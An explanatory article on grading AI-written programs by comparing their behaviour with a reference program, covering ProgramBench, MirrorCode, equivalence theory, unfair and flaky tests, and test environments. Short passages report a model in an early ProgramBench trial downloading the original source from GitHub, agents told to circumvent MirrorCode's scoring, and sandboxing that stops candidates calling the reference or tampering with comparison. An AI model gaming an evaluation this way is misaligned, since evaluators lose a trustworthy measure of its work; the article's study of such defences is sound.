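# Grading AI-written programs by comparing their outputs with a reference program

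## What it means to grade a program by its behaviour

Behavioural grading assesses a program by running it and examining its output, without judging how its source code reads. A common form uses a reference program, which is a trusted implementation of a task such as rebuilding a command-line tool. An AI system writes its own version, called the candidate program. The grader runs both programs on the same inputs under the same settings and compares the results. The candidate passes if the results agree on every input tried.

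*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) applied this on a large scale, using 200 open-source programs that range from small utilities to the FFmpeg media converter and the PHP interpreter. AI agents received only the compiled program and its user documentation, and had to write a new codebase that behaves in the same way. Each hidden test runs the candidate on an input and compares its behaviour with the original's, for instance the text it prints, the files it creates, or its exit code (a number that a program returns to the operating system when it stops). Whatever the grader chooses to compare is the program's observable output. Only that output counts, so an agent can use another programming language or a different algorithm and still pass. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with the evaluator METR, works in much the same way on 25 programs.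 It requires an exact match of output, including on held-out tests, which the AI never sees while it works.

The same comparison is also used outside such benchmarks. When an AI translates a program from C++ to Java, the C++ original can serve as the reference. When a programmer refactors code (tidies its structure without changing what it does) or makes it faster, the old version is the reference. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) cites both tasks as reasons to check automatically that the old and new versions behave alike. Developers can also use the results to train models, rewarding them for passing tests. Yang and colleagues note that their pipeline can produce training data as well as benchmark tasks. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026), which studies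 models that get feedback from running their code, defines a program's reward as the share of its tests that it passes.

Comparing a program's outputs with those of a reference program is attractive partly because nobody has to write down what the program should do. In *Regression verification*, Godlin and Strichman similarly point out that comparing a new version of a program with the old one avoids the problem of specifying the right behaviour.

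### Why graders stopped comparing text

For years, researchers graded programs by comparing their source text with the reference program's, which takes less work than comparing behaviour. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words or symbols two texts share. Edit distance counts the single-character changes that turn one text into the other. In the versions quoted below, both scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

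Programs with different code can behave the same way. Mergesort and insertion sort are different algorithms, but Maveli and colleagues observe that both sort a list of integers and pass the same tests. A small difference in code can also change a program's behaviour. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) note that adding one character, to change `<` to `<=`, can make a correct program wrong.

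*Automating the Correctness Assessment of AI-generated Code for Security Contexts* (Cotroneo, Foggia and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples in assembly language, low-level code in which each line is roughly one processor instruction. The names in capitals are registers, small storage slots inside the processor.

| Task | Reference | Candidate | BLEU-4 | Edit distance score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
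| Copy EAX into EDX | `mov EDX, EAX` | `push EAX`, then `pop EDX` | 0.11 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Clear EDX, then put 5 in its lowest byte | `xor EDX, EDX`, then `mov DL, 5` | `xor EDX, EDX`, then `mov BL, 5` | 0.65 | 0.96 | No |

In the copying task, the candidate moves the value into EDX by way of the stack, a scratch area of memory, and EDX ends up holding the right value. In the other task, DL is the lowest byte of EDX, but BL belongs to a different register, EBX, so the candidate writes the 5 to the wrong place. Ranking the two candidates by either score puts the broken one first.

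These cases are hand-picked. To measure the problem on a larger sample, Cotroneo and colleagues had three experts judge 2,950 snippets from five models, then measured how well each automatic score correlated with the experts' judgements, snippet by snippet. Edit distance reached a correlation of 0.69 and BLEU-4 reached 0.56, where 1 would be perfect. The team's own tool, which simulates the execution of the generated snippet and the reference and compares the final machine states, reached 0.84. The gap was smaller for averages. Averaged over all of a model's snippets, edit distance typically came within 0.08 of the share that the experts accepted, and the execution-based tool came within 0.06. So a text score can give a tolerable estimate of how good a model is overall and still be a poor way to grade individual programs.

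For the task "push zero into the stack", the reference program clears EDX and pushes it, while one model's answer cleared EAX and pushed that. The experts accepted the answer, but the tool rejected it because it also compared the contents of the registers, which differed. This was a false fail, the rejection of a candidate that does what the task asked. About 99% of the tool's disagreements with the experts were rejections of code the experts had accepted. Anyone who grades programs by running them still has to decide which effects count as observable output.

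Code translation shows the same gap at the level of whole functions. In *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) counted a translated function as correct if it returned the same outputs as the reference for the same inputs. Of their model's translations from C++ to Java, 60.9% returned the expected outputs but only 3.1% were identical to the reference text, so requiring an exact text match would have rejected nearly all the working translations. Lachaux and colleagues also say that BLEU does not correlate well with correctness. Their figures give less support for this, since BLEU ranks their six language pairs in the same order as the share of working translations does.

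More elaborate similarity scores are still poor measures of whether code works. Some compare embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents a piece of code. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, tested such scores on the outputs of ten models and found a correlation of only 0.16 with whether the code worked, but 0.72 with editing effort. Editing effort is different from correctness, though it is reasonable to measure if a programmer is going to fix the code by hand.

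Researchers soon moved from comparing programs' text to running tests. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, released 18,356 C++ programs with test cases, and accepted a generated program only if it compiled and passed every test, including hidden ones. They noted that a text score penalises `if (b)` when the reference has `if (b == true)`, although the two mean the same for a true-or-false variable. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for using tests to grade code written from English descriptions, and released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They found that, on four randomly chosen problems, the BLEU scores of right and wrong solutions overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them.

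### Three kinds of agreement

"The two programs behave the same" can mean three things, and much confusion about test results comes from switching between these meanings. In what follows, R(x) is the observable output of the reference program on input x, and C(x) is the candidate's. The equals sign means that two outputs match under the grader's comparison rule, such as an exact match of text or agreement within a numerical tolerance.

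| Relation | Condition | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all inputs | R(x) = C(x) for every x in X | X: everything that anybody could feed to the programs |
| Functional equivalence | R(x) = C(x) for every x in A | A: the inputs that the task allows, a part of X |
| Test agreement | R(x) = C(x) for every x in T | T: a finite list of test inputs x₁, …, xₘ, all taken from A |

Authors do not always distinguish between these. Ravuri and Amarasinghe define functional equivalence over "every possible input". Menet and colleagues sensibly count only the tests that can occur for the task, so that two programs do not count as different because they handle differently a case that the task description never defined. *Compiler validation via equivalence modulo inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) presents a method for finding compiler faults using programs that need to match only on a chosen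 set of inputs, which is the relation named in the title.

A program may also run forever and produce no result. To cover this case, the university course notes *Rice's Theorem* define two programs as equivalent when they halt on exactly the same inputs and produce equal results on those inputs.

Agreement on all inputs guarantees functional equivalence, and functional equivalence guarantees test agreement, but neither converse holds. A single allowed input on which the outputs differ refutes functional equivalence, while matching outputs on a million inputs do not establish it if other allowed inputs remain untested. Yang and colleagues concede that this applies to their own benchmark of 248,853 tests, because any finite suite covers less than the full behaviour of the original program.

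### Why grading rests on test agreement

It would be better to check equivalence itself, but no general procedure can do so, for a reason that goes back to a result Alan Turing published in 1936. Suppose a program H could determine, in finite time, whether any given program halts on any given input. Then someone could use H to write another program, D, which takes a piece of code and runs H to find out whether that code halts when given itself as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops at once if H outputs no. When D is run on its own code, either output from H is wrong, so H cannot exist.

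The step from halting to equivalence is short. Machiry, in *Undecidability of Program Properties*, reproduces a version by Halley Young. Take any program M and any input w, and build two small programs around them:

- `main1` ignores its input and returns 1.
- `main2` ignores its input, runs M on w, and then returns 1.

If M halts on w, both programs always return 1, so they are equivalent. If M never halts on w, `main2` never returns anything, so the programs are not equivalent. A procedure that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could therefore also decide whether M halts on w for every M and w, which Turing proved is impossible.

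Neither fixing the reference nor limiting the allowed inputs is enough by itself to make the grader's problem decidable. The proof already uses a fixed reference, `main1`, that is about as simple as a reference can be. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide whether programs have a given property that depends only on their behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. "Behaves like this reference" is such a property whichever reference is chosen. Limiting the inputs doesn't help because `main2` ignores its input, so the proof holds even if the task allows only one.

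A time limit does help. Cotroneo and colleagues' tool stops after 100 steps and marks the candidate wrong if it has not finished, which happened for 16 of their 2,950 snippets. With a limit like that, every run ends in a definite result, but the number of runs is still a problem. There are 10³⁰ lists of exactly ten whole numbers between 0 and 999, and a grader that checked a billion lists per second would need more than 30 trillion years. There are cleverer methods than trying every input, but Ravuri and Amarasinghe note that checking exact equivalence is coNP-hard in general. Roughly, this means it is at least as hard as confirming that a logical formula is true under every setting of its variables, and no known method does that quickly in all cases.

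For some pairs of programs, there is a proof that the candidate matches the reference, but no procedure can settle the question for every pair a grader might encounter. For arbitrary programs, graders rely on test agreement instead, which means running both programs on each input and comparing their outputs.

### A small example: rounding a mean

For example, a command-line tool might take a list of non-negative integers and print their mean to two decimals, so that `1 2` gives `1.50`. The reference program and an AI-written candidate both compute the mean correctly, and they differ only in how they round a mean exactly halfway between two printable values. The reference rounds it to the even digit, while the candidate rounds it up.

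The list `0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1` has a mean of exactly 0.125, which the reference prints as `0.12` and the candidate prints as `0.13`. The two programs agree on some other ties. For example, five zeros and three ones have a mean of 0.375, and both programs print `0.38` because rounding to the even digit also means rounding up in this case.

The two programs differ on the list with mean 0.125, which is a valid input, so they are not functionally equivalent. If they differed only in their error messages for the input `seven`, they would not agree on every input but would still be functionally equivalent, because the task allows only non-negative integers. Test agreement depends on the test suite. For example, the candidate passes a suite made up of the lists `1 2`, `4 4 4` and `10 20 40`, because both programs print `1.50`, `4.00` and `23.33`.

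## Choosing the reference program and deciding what a test may demand

In the rounding example, printing `0.13` is a mistake only because the grader chose a reference program that prints `0.12`. Before any testing, the grader also has to decide which outputs to compare and how much of the reference's behaviour, including its bugs, a candidate must copy. Mistakes in these decisions cause false fails that adding more tests does not fix.

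### The original program or a new version

The obvious reference is the program that people already use. Benchmark developers could instead write a second version, which might be easier to run, but then any quirk of that version becomes the standard. If they rewrote the averaging tool so that it rounded halves up, the tests would require `0.13` where the original tool outputs `0.12`, and the original would fail.

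*T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 63 tasks that ask an agent to move a codebase from PyTorch to JAX, two frameworks for building machine-learning models. Feng and colleagues wrote their own JAX version for each task, but they recorded the expected results from the PyTorch original and graded their JAX versions like any other candidate. Those versions scored 0.980 out of 1. Individual numerical comparisons came out at about 0.999, which Feng and colleagues treat as the highest score that floating-point noise allows (computers round slightly differently when they do the same arithmetic in another order). If they had used their JAX versions as the reference, small departures from the original would have counted as correct, and a more faithful candidate could have lost marks for not sharing them. Grading the JAX versions as candidates also showed that a good JAX program could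 score well.

Programs change between releases, so the grader has to use a single version of the reference program. ProgramBench compiles each project once and copies that executable into the agent's workspace.

### Which outputs count

A command-line program normally prints its results to one text stream, called standard output, and its error messages to another, called standard error. It also returns an exit code and may create or change files. If the reference is a single function, the grader compares the values that it returns. MirrorCode's exact-match rule covers both text streams, while a single ProgramBench test may check only part of what a program produces. Yang and colleagues print four examples:

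| Program | What happens in the test | What the candidate must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| zstd, a file compressor | The test compresses random bytes, overwrites one byte of the archive and asks the program to check it | Return exit code 0 before the damage and a different code after it |
| DuckDB, a database | The test imports a two-row table and asks for names with a value above 150 | Return exit code 0 and print text that includes `Bob` but not `Alice` |
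| PHP, a language interpreter | The test runs a script that prints its own arguments | Return exit code 0, print the count `3`, and end the next line with `a,b c` |
| FFmpeg, a media converter | The test passes a short silent recording through the program without re-encoding it | Output exactly the same bytes and print nothing to standard error |

The zstd test sensibly doesn't require the original's exact archive. A file can be compressed in many valid ways, so requiring an exact match would reject candidates whose archives unpack perfectly. The FFmpeg test can require every byte to match because its command copies the audio unchanged.

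Each extra output a grader compares gives it another way to reject a working program. Cotroneo and colleagues' tool rejected working programs when it compared registers that the task never mentioned. But if the grader ignores an output, mistakes in it go unnoticed. Error messages are difficult because a person can usually understand any reasonable wording, while a script that searches for a particular phrase may break if the phrase changes.

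### What ProgramBench gives the agent

A ProgramBench agent works in a sealed Linux environment. File permissions let it run the original program but not read the program's contents, so it cannot use a decompiler, a tool that turns compiled code back into something like source code. The agent gets the original project's documentation, from which another AI agent has removed the source code and any description of how the program works inside. It also gets test files that it could not easily make, such as images or files in unusual formats, but it has to write ordinary text inputs, such as PHP scripts, itself.

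The agent has no internet access, because in an early trial that allowed it, a model worked out which project it was copying and downloaded the source code from GitHub. Yang and colleagues therefore left out programs that need a live connection, such as a terminal reader for Wikipedia. They kept 18 networking tools that an agent can try out against a server on the same machine. The agent has up to six hours and 1,000 steps, and submits source code with a build script.

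Under these rules, much of the specification is in the executable. The documentation lists commands and options, but an agent has to run the executable to see exactly what an option prints. Yang and colleagues examined four models' actions in detail, and each model directed between 23% and 34% of its actions at the original program.

MirrorCode gives its agents more information. They too can run the original program but not read its code, and they also get example test inputs, which Epoch AI includes to define the scope of the task. They can use a scoring tool to see how their code does on the visible tests. On average, 34% of the tests are held out.

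### Whether a candidate must copy bugs

ProgramBench treats the original executable as the complete specification, so a test may check anything the program does consistently and observably, whether or not its developers intended it. Yang and colleagues argue that the agent can discover any such behaviour by running the same command as the test. They also found that separating meaningful behaviour from accidents of implementation was too subjective to do at scale. For example, the eighth decimal place of a result may be irrelevant in one program but essential in another that calculates a satellite's path.

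They checked how often incidental implementation details might affect the results. In five of the 200 tasks, including a calculator, a plotting tool and a molecular simulator, the order of arithmetic or a rounding choice could plausibly change the output. They inspected the tests for those five tasks and found none that depended on such details, though under their own principle such tests would have been fair.

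Copying bugs makes sense if the new program has to replace the old one, because other software may rely on the old program's actual behavior. It makes less sense if the aim is to find out whether an AI can write a good program of a certain kind. A software engineer who attempted MirrorCode tasks by hand described the difficulty in an online discussion of ProgramBench. Most programs have bugs, the engineer wrote, and copying a program faithfully means working out what it was meant to do and what goes wrong, then making your own version go wrong in the same way. With some of the less polished programs, this meant spoiling a clean design to get the same odd values. Even with a tool that generates many inputs to look for edge cases, the engineer could not recall ever getting a perfect score.

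This is one person's experience, but the problem is general. A bug often follows from how the original program is built. A candidate with a different structure won't naturally have the same bug, so its author has to add special code to imitate it. Even if an agent is free to choose its own design, it benefits less from that freedom as the tests cover more bugs.

According to the same engineer, MirrorCode's developers dealt with this by spending much of their time filtering out programs that would be unfair to ask anyone to copy. Some obscure requirements remain. The best AI-written copies of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an edge case in a niche command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls these copies near-perfect, but the benchmark does not count the task as solved. That result is correct because the task was to reproduce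 the program exactly. It would probably have been a false fail if the task had been to write a toolkit that biologists could use.

### The dispute over undocumented commands

Yang and colleagues write that solutions which fail their tests are "definitively incorrect". That can be true only if every test uses an input that the task allows, and it is hard to argue that a task includes a feature nobody told the agent about. Their audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the program's documentation. (A subcommand is a named function within a larger program, such as `size` in `seqtk size`.)

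An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, disputes this. Its hypothetical example is a program that behaves normally until somebody types a secret string that opens a backdoor. An agent could discover the backdoor by typing the string, but would have no reason to try it. The essay also gives a real example from one of the 200 tasks, seqtk, a toolkit for DNA sequence files. According to the essay, the hidden tests use two subcommands that the documentation given to the agent never mentions. One finds runs of a repeated DNA letter, and the other counts short sequences.

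The program's source code supports part of this. In the copy of *seqtk.c* distributed with Debian Linux, the built-in help lists 22 commands, but the program accepts 24. The two missing from the help are `hrun` (which the essay misspells as "hrum") and `kfreq`. If a user types an unrecognised name, the program prints an error without suggesting alternatives, so an agent would have to guess the names or remember them from its training data. A script could find `hrun` by trying all 456,976 possible four-letter names in lower case, but Yang and colleagues say they do not want to encourage agents to probe a program exhaustively with random inputs.

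The essay is the only evidence that ProgramBench's tests use these commands, since the source code does not show whether they do. Debian's copy is version 1.4, which may not be the version that ProgramBench compiled, and a README file could mention commands that the help leaves out. If the essay describes the tests and documentation correctly, the audit missed at least one task. Such tests could arise because the AI agent that wrote them could read the source code and was told to run as many lines of it as possible, which gave it as much reason to test hidden commands as documented ones.

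The essay goes too far in calling the whole benchmark impossible. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026) reports that GPT 5.5 solved one of the tasks a week after the launch. John Yang, interviewed for the same series, recalled that people had also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out. (Yang helped create SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark that asks models to fix real problems reported on GitHub.) Yang's comparison is a good answer to people who think the tasks are too hard, but the seqtk objection is about missing information.

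Yang and colleagues also argue that every task is solvable by construction, since the tests check only consistent behaviour that the agent can observe. This shows that a passing program exists, but not that anyone could work out how to write it from what the agent receives. A human solving some of the tasks under the same rules would be better evidence, but they ran no formal study of human performance. A single unfair test can prevent a task from being counted as solved, because the candidate must pass every test.

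### Tests that the reference program itself fails

A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* complained that every test suite they looked at had many tests marked "gold_fail", meaning that the original program fails them. One suite had 79, about 10% of its tests. The commenter thought this suggested that the tests did not really measure whether a program was correct.

ProgramBench discards the marked tests before grading, so they cannot directly lower a candidate's score. The original program defines the right answer, so if it fails a test, either the test's expected result is wrong or the program's output varies from run to run. If ProgramBench had kept the 79 marked tests, the original program and a perfect copy of it would each have scored about 90%.

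If the discarded tests were mostly about one feature, the suite may barely check that feature, and a candidate that gets it wrong could pass. Discarding tests therefore makes false passes more likely, but not false fails. A high discard rate is also a reason to check the remaining tests more carefully, since the same AI agent wrote them.

Tests that the original fails only occasionally are a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues run each test several times on the original and discard any that do not pass every time, but this can miss a rare failure. For example, the zstd test in the table above sets the middle byte of the archive to 255 and passes only if the program reports the damage. Random data does not compress, so that byte is random too, and about once in 256 runs it is already 255. The archive is then undamaged, and the program fails the test for correctly reporting no fault.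 Ten trial runs would expose this flaw only about 4% of the time. The risk from a single test is tiny, but a few such flaws could matter in a suite of several hundred tests where a candidate must pass every one.

### When the agent cannot run the reference

ProgramBench's main defence against charges of unfairness is that the agent can run the original program. SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark with 731 public tasks, lacks this defence. Its tasks come from the history of real software projects. An agent reads a description of a change and edits the project's code, and hidden tests then grade the result. The reference is the change the project's developers made, which the agent is not supposed to see. If a test requires something that the description omits and the surrounding code doesn't hint at, the agent has no fair way to find out.

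In 2026 OpenAI checked how often the tests and descriptions were at fault and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) labelled as broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and labelled 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

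The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project. The description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. OpenAI explains that developers write such tests to check one particular change, not every possible way of making it.

It would be wrong to conclude that 30% of the tasks reject good work. The audit found four main faults:

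- tests that enforce details the description never gave
- descriptions that leave out requirements nobody could reasonably guess
- descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour
- tests that check too little, so that incomplete work passes

The last of these produces false passes. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. Subtracting these leaves about 25% and 23% of tasks, respectively, with a main fault that could make good work fail. These figures are rough because reviewers could give a task several labels. They are close to the top of the range reported by a commenter on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, who went through the whole benchmark and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests required the exact class names that the developers had used.

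The true figure could be higher, since OpenAI's reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter did not select. But models must have passed some of the faulty tasks, because the best score on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, and only 75% to 77% of tasks remain if about a quarter can reject good work. The models either guessed what the tests required or, as the commenter suspects, remembered the original code.

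Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* also shows that tests reject working solutions in practice. It describes 152 solutions that failed the benchmark's tests although the company's AI judge, which doesn't run the code, had rated them above the average passing solution. When the company sorted these cases with the help of a language model, it found that 23% were valid solutions with a different design from the developers'. Another 47% were near misses that really were broken, often by something small such as a faulty import. The 23% is a share of hand-picked disagreements, not of all failures, and Faros AI sells the kind of grading that this result favours.

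SWE-Bench Pro was supposed to improve on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems with similar faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 of those problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, and in 35.5% the tests required particular implementation details. These percentages don't apply to the whole set, because problems that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to be faulty. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the set would be faulty.

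### Proposals for fairer tests

The simplest proposal in *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* is to test only behaviour that an agent could reasonably find. People will disagree about what is reasonable, as the essay acknowledges, but much of the checking needs no judgement. A script could list every subcommand and option that the tests use and search the agent's documentation for each one. If the essay is right about seqtk, this search would have flagged the `hrun` and `kfreq` subcommands.

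Checks like this can miss cases where a documented command behaves in a way that nobody would think to try. Vetto, a company that builds tasks of this kind, uses AI agents to look for and repair unfair tests, and leaves unclear cases to human reviewers. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* presents 50 tasks made in this way. OpenAI would rather have experienced developers write new benchmarks than collect tests from old projects. That should reduce the number of tests written for one particular solution, but it takes a lot of skilled work.

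Another approach is to give the agent more information. The essay suggests letting it see some of the tests, or at least telling it which ones it failed. MirrorCode already does something like this with its example inputs and scoring tool. In seqtk's case, the agent would have learned that `hrun` existed from one example that used it. The grader has to hide some tests, because an agent that could see them all might store the expected answers. But the hidden tests can cover the same commands as the visible ones, with different inputs.

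The essay also suggests giving important tests more weight, perhaps 100 points for a central feature and 1 for an obscure one. This would reduce the effect of an unfair test on a partial score, but it makes no difference if a candidate has to pass every test. Another option is to check whether software that relies on the candidate still works. For example, one test of a C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude models was whether it could compile the Linux kernel. This kind of test ignores quirks that no other program depends on, but it is only possible when such software exists, and it may be hard to tell from a failure deep inside the kernel what the compiler got wrong.

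One commenter on the essay proposed replacing the fixed test suite with an opponent, a language model that would read the code of both programs and look for an input on which they differ. The agent would fix the problem, and the opponent would search again until it found nothing or the agent ran out of attempts. Hidden commands would be less unfair, because the agent would learn about each one as soon as it lost a point over it. But the result would depend on how good the opponent was, and a strong one might never run out of differences to find in a program the size of FFmpeg.

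## Running both programs under the same settings and comparing outputs

The same program can print different things on different machines. On a computer with German regional settings, the averaging tool from the rounding example might print `1,50` where another computer prints `1.50`. A grader who ran the reference on one machine and an identical candidate on the other would see a difference that has nothing to do with the candidate's code. The usual procedure for avoiding such false differences has five steps:

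1. Fix everything outside the two programs that could affect their output, normally by using containers. (A container is a sealed package that holds a program together with the system files and libraries it needs.)
2. Run the reference several times on each test input, and drop any test whose output varies.
3. Run the candidate on the same inputs, in a container that does not include the reference.
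4. Save everything the candidate outputs.
5. Compare the saved output with the reference's, outside the candidate's container.

Keeping the reference out of the candidate's container stops a candidate from calling the reference and returning its output. ProgramBench deletes every file that matches the original executable before it grades a candidate. T2J-Bench grades its JAX programs on a system without PyTorch or a network connection, so a program that secretly relies on PyTorch crashes. Comparing the outputs outside the container stops a candidate from tampering with the comparison.

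### The settings and what they prevent

| Setting to fix | False difference it prevents |
|---|---|
| Container contents | The candidate fails because a file or tool that the test needs is missing |
| Operating system | File paths contain `\` on one system and `/` on the other |
| Library versions | A newer library words an error message differently |
| Locale (regional settings) | One program sorts `apple` before `Banana` and the other sorts it after |
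| Clock and time zone | The reference printed Monday's date, and the candidate runs on Tuesday |
| Random seed (the number that starts a random-number generator) | The two programs shuffle the same list into different orders |
| Thread count (how many parts of a program run at once) | Lines appear in another order, or a sum rounds differently |
| Time limit and computing power | A slow machine stops a working candidate before it finishes |

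A container keeps many of these settings the same for both programs. Yang and colleagues use Docker, a common container system, to standardise how ProgramBench's programs format times and sort text. But a container normally uses the clock of the machine it runs on, so a grader has to set a false date or avoid tests that print the current date. The time limit also needs some slack, and T2J-Bench allows its longest runs roughly twice the original's running time.

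Environments are easy to set up incorrectly. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) checked InterCode-Bash, a benchmark that runs an AI-written shell command and a reference command in two matching containers. In 32 of its 224 tasks, a valid command failed because of a fault in the container, such as a missing file or tool. An error in the script that reset the containers also made their file systems diverge, so the two commands could start from different states.

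An easy way to find such faults is to grade an answer already known to be correct. *SWE-bench* tasks come with the developers' own fix, and *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes running these fixes through a custom grader. On 23 of 50 tasks, the fix failed every time, mostly because of faults in the grader or its environment. The researchers then replaced many of the tasks and pinned each container image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents that changes if anyone rebuilds the image with a different library.

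Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, measured how much the environment matters. They reran 1,929 archived gradings of AI-written code changes, each three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. When they used rebuilt container images and took the majority of three runs as the verdict, 16 of the verdicts (0.83%) changed. None of this changed which agent came out best or how three versions of the system ranked. The best agent had solved 100 tasks and the runner-up 87, so the result is reassuring for rankings with wide gaps, but less so for a developer who needs the right verdict on one program.

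### When identical settings favour the reference

Graders often cut off the network because online content changes and an agent could download the answer. But some tests need a connection. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) excludes nine SWE-bench Verified tasks because their tests post data to a web service or fetch live pages, so they timed out in every offline run, regardless of the candidate.

Without a network, the grader must also supply in advance any libraries that a program would normally download. Giving both programs only the reference's libraries can make a candidate fail, because it may need others. Ding and colleagues tested this on Go tasks where the reference solution changes a library version. They built a store of the versions that the reference uses, copying the approach of an existing training system. Of 15 AI-written solutions that had passed the official tests, six failed with this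 store, and all six passed once the researchers added the versions those solutions needed. On one task, solutions from three different models each used a version of the same library that the reference did not use.

Ding and colleagues chose these tasks because problems seemed likely, so six in 15 is not a general failure rate. When they turned off the network for a broader sample, there were no failures among the 59 Go solutions that this could have affected. Even so, the reference passed on all 11 chosen tasks, so grading a known-correct answer would not have revealed the problem. A grader should use fixed versions of whatever the task specifies and let each candidate program use its own libraries, except any that contain the answer.

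### Finding tests that vary from run to run

Even when the settings match, some tests are flaky, meaning they give different results on the same program, as the zstd test occasionally does. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) lists four common causes: outside services, checks that depend on timing, random data, and race conditions, in which the result depends on which part of a program finishes first.

*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that a test's code often isn't enough to tell whether the test is flaky, because flakiness also depends on where the test runs. Graders therefore have to run the tests repeatedly. SWE-Milestone runs its test suite three times and drops any test whose result changes. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) runs the reference solution three times in separate containers and keeps a task only if all three runs give identical results.

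Three runs are enough to catch most tests that fail often. If a test fails half the time, three runs have a 75% chance of showing both a pass and a failure. But the grader would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching a test that fails once in 1,000 runs. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) warns that even the 10,000 runs used in its study cannot guarantee finding every rare case.

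ProgramBench has a median of 770 tests per task, and a candidate has to pass them all. Suppose that each test fails at random once in 1,000 runs, even for a perfect program, and that the failures are independent. The chance that a perfect program passes all of them is

0.999⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 0.46

so it would fail more often than it passed. The failure rate here is an assumption, not a measurement of ProgramBench. If it were one in 10,000, the perfect program would pass about 93% of the time. To raise that to 99%, each test would have to fail less than once in about 77,000 runs, which no grader could confirm with a few trial runs. Larger suites are even less forgiving. ProgramBench's largest has 14,645 tests, and at one failure in 1,000 a perfect program would pass them all about once in two million attempts. The odds are better if failures come in clusters, for instance because a machine was briefly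 overloaded, since more runs then have no failures at all.

The grader can repeat a failed test and count the failure only if it happens again. With a failure rate of one in 1,000, this raises the perfect program's chance of passing all 770 tests to 99.9%. But it also helps unreliable candidates. One that gives the wrong answer half the time would pass a test with one retry 75% of the time. It is safer to also rerun the reference many times on the same test. If the reference sometimes fails too, the test is faulty, but if only the candidate varies, the candidate is probably at fault.

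### Exact comparison in MirrorCode

MirrorCode uses the strictest comparison rule. Each of its programs has hundreds to thousands of tests, and each test runs the program on a fixed input. According to Epoch AI, the scoring system copies the agent's code to a separate sandbox (an isolated environment) that does not contain the original program. It runs the tests there and checks whether the code's standard output and standard error are both identical to the original's, character by character.

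Under this rule, `1.50` with a space after it is wrong. The rule can create extra work for an agent that has to use a different language from the original. On MirrorCode's leaderboard, agents write most programs in both Go and Ada. By default, Ada's standard routine prints 1.5 as ` 1.50000E+00`, so an Ada version of the averaging tool would fail every test until the agent changed the format.

Exact comparison needs no judgement, and nobody can adjust it afterwards to favour a candidate. It also leaves little room for cheating. Epoch AI told agents to get a high score by circumventing the evaluation, and none succeeded against the current version of it. Exact comparison suits programs whose output has one correct form, such as a checksum, or whose output other software will read. It is too strict if the reference program's output could reasonably have looked different.

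### Looser rules for text

A grader can relax exact comparison by ignoring particular kinds of difference. Each relaxation can also hide a real mistake:

| Rule | When it is right | Mistake it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised text: remove extra spaces, unify line endings, replace dates or temporary file names with a placeholder | The differences carry no meaning | Wrong indentation in a program that formats Python code, where indentation changes the meaning |
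| Order-free comparison: sort both outputs before comparing them | The task does not specify an order, as with a database query that does not ask for sorted rows | Output in the wrong order from a program that was supposed to sort it |

An order-free rule should still count repeated lines. Otherwise, a candidate that prints a row once passes when the reference prints it twice.

Sometimes two outputs give the same information in forms that no simple clean-up can reconcile. Westenfelder and colleagues give the example of a request to print the disk usage of the current folder. The command `du -s .` prints a plain number, while `du -d 0 -h` prints a size with a unit. Both answer the request, but InterCode-Bash gave the pair a low score because it compared outputs by the words they shared. Westenfelder and colleagues instead gave a language model the original request and had it compare the outputs.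 They report that this method judged whether two commands were equivalent with 95% accuracy, 16 percentage points better than earlier methods.

That would still mean one wrong verdict in 20, and the model can give a different verdict if asked again. A language model is therefore a poor judge when a candidate must pass all 770 tests in a suite. It is more useful for loosely written requests that many answers would satisfy. If the task were to copy `du` itself, the difference between the two outputs would be an error.

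### How close two numbers have to be

Graders can allow for floating-point noise with a tolerance, a limit on how far apart two numbers may be.

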